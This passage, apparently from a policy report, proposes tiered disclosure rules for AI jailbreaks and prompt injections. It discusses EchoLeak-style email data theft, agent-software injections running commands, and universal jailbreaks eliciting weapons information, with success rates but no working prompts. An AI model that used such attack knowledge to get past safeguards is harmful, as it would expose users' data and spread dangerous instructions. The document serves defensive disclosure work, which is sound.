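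Setting a deadline, as Rapid7 does, creates a further risk. Anthropic requires reports to be unconditional and forbids threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. A researcher who published when the deadline passed, without Anthropic's written confirmation, would break the policy and could lose the safe harbour, even if Anthropic did not regard a polite deadline as a threat. This legal risk is greatest for researchers whom the vendor is ignoring, who also have the most need for a deadline.

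Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produces them. When a finder says that a flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary process and shows which authorities to contact.

### When a prompt injection gets a CVE number

Organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign its catalogue numbers, and for a large company's products that is often the company itself.

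Whether a prompt injection gets a CVE number depends mainly on what it does. EchoLeak received one because an outsider could use it to steal data from a particular product. It didn't matter that the attacker used ordinary language instead of code. Piao and colleagues describe this approach as judging AI flaws by their outcome, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it attacks a database or a language model. An injection that only makes an assistant write a silly summary would have a much weaker claim to a number.

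EchoLeak also shows that a flaw in a hosted product can get a CVE number even when customers have nothing to install. A business can still use the number to find the advisory and check its records for signs of the attack.

Most jailbreaks don't fit easily into CVE, the catalogue for conventional security flaws. The user gets an answer that the vendor wanted to withhold, but nobody breaks into another person's account or takes their data. There is often no fixed version to list either. FLARE-AI's reports therefore work with both CVE and AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, which is used for flaws specific to AI. A single jailbreak may also affect a dozen models from different vendors. Each vendor might fix it, partly fix it or reject the report, so one entry would need to record the status of every model separately.

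## Which disclosure tier fits which finding?

A finder who knows where to send a report still has to decide what everyone else should see. Besides publishing the prompt immediately or keeping it secret, the finder can warn people without showing them the attack, wait to publish the prompt until a fix works, or give it only to those who need it.

The five tiers below order these choices from most open to most closed. The scheme is new but combines existing practices. No vendor or coordinator uses all of it, and its deadlines are judgements based on what software companies already do.

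| Tier | What the public gets | Who gets the artifact, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full release | An advisory and the artifact | Everyone, together with the advisory |
| 2. Delayed release | An advisory first | Everyone, after someone has checked the fix and a further delay has passed |
| 3. Test release | An advisory and a harmless test | The vendor; everyone else gets only the test |
| 4. Split release | A summary | Affected vendors and vetted researchers |
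| 5. Closed release | Statistics, at a later date | Affected vendors and government bodies |

### Who already works this way

Rapid7 used full release for the Grandstream telephones. In AI, 0DIN gives away a scanner with 179 attack probes, and NVIDIA gives away a similar one called garak. Even a research tool needs checking before full release. In 2025 Barton-Cooper was planning to publish a program that wrote examples of AI agents misbehaving, which researchers could use to train monitors. He then found that two or three hours of changes turned one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak.

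Several security companies practise delayed release. Securin checks a vendor's fix within ten business days and withholds its proof of concept for 30 to 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install the fix. Trail of Bits publishes details 30 days after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally sets the same 30-day wait for flaws the company reports from January 2027 onward.

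AI researchers have a looser rule. *LLM Security*, a 2025 tutorial, advises them to notify the vendor, wait a fixed period, commonly 30 to 90 days, and then release the details. It adds that venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a large research society, have required disclosure since April 2025. The period ends whether or not the vendor has fixed anything, so a researcher can follow the advice and still publish a jailbreak that works. Under the delayed-release tier, the researcher would also have to wait for a working fix.

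The nearest software example of test release is the Rapid7 scanner that runs Metasploit's safe checks without its exploits. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* also allows the programme to send protective filters to customers of its parent company, TrendAI, when it tells the vendor about a flaw. The filters give those customers some protection without showing them the attack.

A harmless test is less reliable for AI than for a telephone. *LLM Security* notes that an attack's success on a language model depends on what it asks for, so the same wording may fail when it asks for hate speech and work when it asks for something else. An assistant has the flaw if it obeys a planted request to add a nonsense word to a summary, but one that ignores this request may still obey a different one. The advisory should warn users that a negative result doesn't rule out the flaw.

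Closed release happens whenever a vendor's bounty requires finders to stay silent. Anthropic has run such a bounty for classifiers it had not yet deployed. These programmes lack public statistics, though Anthropic publishes them for the software flaws its models find in other people's code. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. A similar count for jailbreaks would supply the statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse.

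### How finders have split their artifacts

Split release has the most examples in AI, and they differ in what the finder withholds. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 risk patterns in language models, many of which involve a system acting on unchecked material. The public set contains the test method, scoring rules, summary results and edited prompts. Where a model had written something close to attack code, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and system calls with placeholders. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which peer reviewers can see in confidence and affected vendors can use for repairs and regression tests.

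Schwarz kept the steps in their original order in the public version because the order shows how the attack works. A skilled programmer could probably fill in some of the placeholders, so the editing mainly stops people who could not have written the code themselves.

Harry Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* withholds the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five test tasks, but the released material includes the attacker, a language model trained to write such prompts. In the study, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three times with its first message. Anyone who can run it could probably generate new prompts as good as the withheld ones, in which case withholding them achieves little. The study ran it on four high-end processors, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

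0DIN runs split release as a business. Its *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones in August 2026, and offered customers "hundreds of days of early access". A public notice describes the technique in a sentence or two and gives the affected models and a severity rating. Customers get the full prompts, their variants and signatures for detecting them.

Under 0DIN's terms of October 2026, the timing of disclosure depends on the kind of flaw. If the flaw is in an application, the vendor gets up to 120 days, or about a month if 0DIN cannot reach the vendor. If the flaw is in a model, 0DIN publishes only when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. The rule for models sets no final date, so a jailbreak that vendors never fix may never become public.

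Barton-Cooper chose split release for the universal jailbreak he found. He tested it on 23 models and published the success rates and the general techniques it combined. He withheld the prompt and how the techniques fitted together. Affected vendors and AI safety institutes can request the unedited version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

His reasons were that other researchers had already documented every technique, that defenders and the public needed to know such prompts still worked, and that most of the danger lay in the reusable prompt. He had been contacting vendors since September 2025, and some had released new models without fixing the flaw. He was unsure whether even an outline revealed too much, and acknowledged that naming weak models could direct attackers to them.

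### How a commitment shows that a prompt has not changed

If a prompt stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether the version an auditor sees next year is the one the vendor received this year. A finder could improve the prompt after a fix and then claim the fix failed, or a vendor could falsely accuse an honest finder of doing so. A cryptographic commitment can settle the dispute without making the prompt public, and Schwarz offers one to reviewers and affected vendors.

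The finder puts the prompt and the test results in a file, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*. A hash function, *H*, turns the two into a short string of characters:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

The finder publishes the hash *c* and keeps the random number *r* and the file *m* private. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from *c* or find a different file that gives the same *c*. An auditor who later receives *r* and *m* computes the hash again. If the result matches *c*, the file is the original, since changing even a comma would produce a different hash. The random number prevents people from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against *c*.

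Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a working system of this kind for software flaws. The company writes each finding in a fixed format, since a stray space would change the hash, and hashes it with a standard function called SHA-3-512. Before notifying the maintainers, it publishes only the hash and a date. It adds severity ratings after sending the report and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then download the file and check it against the hash.

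Each file also contains a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic can therefore publish the report, keep the code private and still prove later which code it had. Someone who finds a jailbreak could do the same with the prompt.

A commitment does not show that the prompt ever worked, that the finder recorded the results honestly, or when the commitment was made. Anthropic warns that the dates on its list come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A finder should therefore send the hash to the vendor and an outside coordinator on the day of the report. A dishonest finder could also hash a hundred files and reveal only the most flattering one, which is harder if the list of hashes is public and permanent, as Anthropic's is.

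Sealing prompts would help in disputes like Kuszmar's with Anthropic. If he had sealed his Inception prompts when he reported them, an auditor could now confirm that he later tried the same ones on Claude.

### Five questions, in order

The following questions determine the tier:

1. How severe is the worst output?
2. How broad is the technique?
3. Can the vendor fix it, and can someone check the fix?
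4. Does it work on other vendors' models, or on open-weight models?
5. Must users act to be safe?

Severity comes first because it can decide the tier by itself. If the worst output could help someone kill many people, the artifact belongs in closed release whatever the other answers are. If a search engine would return the same information, full release may be reasonable. For a prompt injection, severity depends on the action it causes. 0DIN's starting ratings are low to medium for reading a user's data, medium to high for changing it, and high to severe for running commands.

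The finder should judge how severe the finding would be after publication, when everyone has the prompt. An existing rating may not be enough. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic* rates a jailbreak low in severity, but puts it at "Significant Risk" on a separate scale for harm to society. The notice covers 18 models, and the test topics included a nerve agent.

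A finder has to judge a prompt that works on many kinds of requests by the most dangerous answer the model could give, even if they have tried it only on mild ones. Testing for that answer takes specialists, and many finders cannot safely ask for weapons instructions. Finders can ask the vendor or a government institute to run the test, and they should not publish the prompt until they have the result.

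The third question separates flaws in the surrounding software from flaws that only a classifier blocks. If the vendor has closed the route that an injection used to send out data, the finder can repeat the attack and see it fail every time. But a classifier may let the same attack through once in several hundred attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, so a hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of 3%.

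Delayed release suits a flaw whose fix also stops reworded attacks. If the fix stops only the reported wording, the prompt should stay in split release. In the invented harm model, publishing at once and withholding did equal harm when about 0.7% of attacks still worked after the fix. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 430 failed attempts in a row for each wording tested.

If the technique works on other vendors' products, each vendor needs the report, and the working exploit has to wait for the slowest one to patch. The advisory should not wait, or one slow vendor could keep everyone uninformed. Waiting does not help with an open-weight model, since the vendor cannot patch existing copies.

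The last question mostly affects when to warn users. If they have to install an update or turn off a feature, they need an advisory as soon as they can do so. If the vendor can fix everything on its own servers, users lose much less by hearing about the flaw after the fix.

### Five findings

| Finding | Worst output | Can the vendor fix it? | Must users act? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a hosted assistant | Stolen messages and files | Yes, by closing the route | Usually not | Delayed release |
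| Injection in agent software that users update | Commands run on the user's computer | Yes, with a patch | Yes | Test release, then delayed release |
| Jailbreak that yields only widely available information | Nothing new | Partly | No | Full release |
| Universal jailbreak of hosted models that reaches weapons information | Weapons instructions | Partly | They cannot | Closed release |
| The same jailbreak on an open-weight model | Weapons instructions | Not in existing copies | Only companies that run the model | Closed release, with no end date |

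#### An injection in a hosted assistant

Suppose an attacker can steal a user's messages by sending an email that the assistant will read, as with EchoLeak. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. Once the vendor has blocked the attack and the finder has confirmed that it fails, the advisory should come out the same day so that businesses can search their records for earlier thefts.

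The usual 30-day wait before releasing the artifact gives users time to install a patch, but here they have nothing to install, so a week or two is enough unless other companies' assistants have the same weakness. If the vendor has only trained a classifier to recognise the email, the wording should stay in split release. If there is no fix after 60 days, Rapid7's default, the finder should publish an advisory listing the connections businesses should switch off, without the working attack.

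#### An injection in agent software

The flaw in GitHub Copilot that let planted text run commands on a programmer's computer is of this kind. The advisory should come out with the patch, along with a harmless test, such as checking the version number or having the agent create an empty file. The full attack can follow 30 days later.

That delay is less useful than it once was, because attackers can study the patch. But owners can already use the test to check whether they need to update, so they lose little by waiting for the rest. If attackers are already using the flaw, the warning has to come sooner. Anthropic aims to disclose such flaws after 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. An advisory published before the patch should list temporary protections.

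#### A jailbreak that yields only widely available information

A prompt that gets a chatbot to swear, or to explain something found in library books, can go straight to full release, where anyone can use it to test later models. The vendor may not want a private report. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks.

The finder's main task is to check that a prompt that looks harmless doesn't also work for dangerous requests, because nobody can take it back once it is published. A finder who cannot establish how broad the prompt is should publish only a summary and give the vendor or an institute 30 days to test the prompt. If neither replies, the prompt stays private, because a lack of reply is not evidence that it is safe.

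#### A universal jailbreak of hosted models that reaches weapons information

If a prompt works on several vendors' models, the finder should send it on the same day to all of those vendors and to a government body that can test it, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK's AI Security Institute. The prompt should stay private even after a fix, because it may work on the next model. The public should later learn when the finder reported it, how many vendors were affected and how long each took to respond.

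Once every vendor has a fix that passes testing, the finder can also describe the technique in general terms. Barton-Cooper published his outline before then. He had a reasonable case, because the techniques were already public and private reports had not persuaded every vendor to act. An outline like his would be much harder to defend for a jailbreak based on a new idea.

#### The same jailbreak on an open-weight model

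Barton-Cooper's prompt also worked on models that anyone can download. Three DeepSeek models each gave fully harmful answers to at least 97% of 179 dangerous requests, according to an automated grader. Copies of those models will remain vulnerable, so waiting will not make the prompt safe to release.

The finder should tell the developer and the main companies that run the model for customers. The public should learn within weeks that the model's safeguards can be bypassed, so that businesses can choose another model or add their own protections. That warning does not need to describe the technique.

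Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret achieves less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a skilled attacker who has the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing, without any jailbreak. Withholding the prompt still keeps the easiest method from people who lack that skill. If a prompt works on both hosted and open-weight models, it should stay private even after vendors have fixed the hosted ones.

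### Objections and deadlines

#### Vetting excludes outsiders

Vetting favours people with institutional backing or a budget. Schwarz automatically grants access only to reviewers and affected vendors, and 0DIN's customers pay.

Whoever holds a restricted set should publish the criteria for access and answer each request within 14 days. Applicants without an institutional affiliation should be able to offer a reference from an established researcher instead. If the holder refuses or does not answer in time, an outside coordinator could review the decision, although one would first have to agree to do this. Many applicants do not need to see the prompts. They could submit their classifier, and the holder could run the prompts against it and return the scores. Outsiders should get no more access than this to prompts that elicit weapons information.

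#### Restricted sets leak

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If every recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and nearly 40% with fifty. The holder should therefore start with the vendors, who need the prompt to fix the flaw, and add researchers only when they have a specific use for it. Small differences between the copies can help identify who leaked it.

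After a leak, the holder should tell every affected vendor the same day and publish an advisory within 72 hours, about as fast as Rapid7 publishes when attackers are already using a flaw. The advisory still should not include the prompt, because publishing a prompt that has leaked to one private forum would make it available to everyone else.

#### Vendors stall

If a vendor has not answered within 15 days, the finder should take the report to an outside coordinator. Anthropic sets itself that limit when it reports flaws in other people's software, and Securin goes to CERT/CC or CISA after 14 business days. OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds elsewhere lets it inform coordinators or the public without the vendor's consent. AI companies that claim this right have little justification for denying it to people who find flaws in their models.

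After 45 days, CERT/CC's usual limit, the finder should publish a notice that names the vendor and product and includes the severity and the date of the report. A vendor that is making progress could have 14 more days, the extension Anthropic offers. In closed release, where publishing the prompt is not a credible threat, the notice would disclose only that a severe jailbreak remains unfixed. The government body that received the report could then press the vendor privately, and customers could ask about the jailbreak.

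A vendor's confidentiality terms may prevent a finder from doing any of this, so finders should settle the right to escalate before signing. Deadlines also give frustrated finders a reason not to publish everything at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break their commitments.

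#### A summary may let others rebuild the prompt

Summaries differ in how much they reveal. Some of 0DIN's notices name two broad tactics that any experienced reader would know, while others describe a particular combination of disguises in enough detail to suggest a prompt. Barton-Cooper was more careful with one part of his results. He measured how much each component of his prompt contributed but numbered the components instead of naming them, so readers can see that one mattered most without learning what it was.

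A finder can test a summary by giving a colleague who has not seen the prompt a day to rebuild the attack from it. If the colleague succeeds, the summary needs less detail. An AI model could do the same test more cheaply, but if it refuses, the summary would look safer than it is. In early trials for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

An attacker may have more than a day, so timing has to provide some of the protection. The public notice should leave out the technique altogether until the fix has passed its check, and a general description can follow 30 days later. An expert needed weeks to reproduce the UK AI Security Institute's partly described attack, which suggests that leaving out the right details can delay attackers for about as long as a vendor needs to make a first repair.
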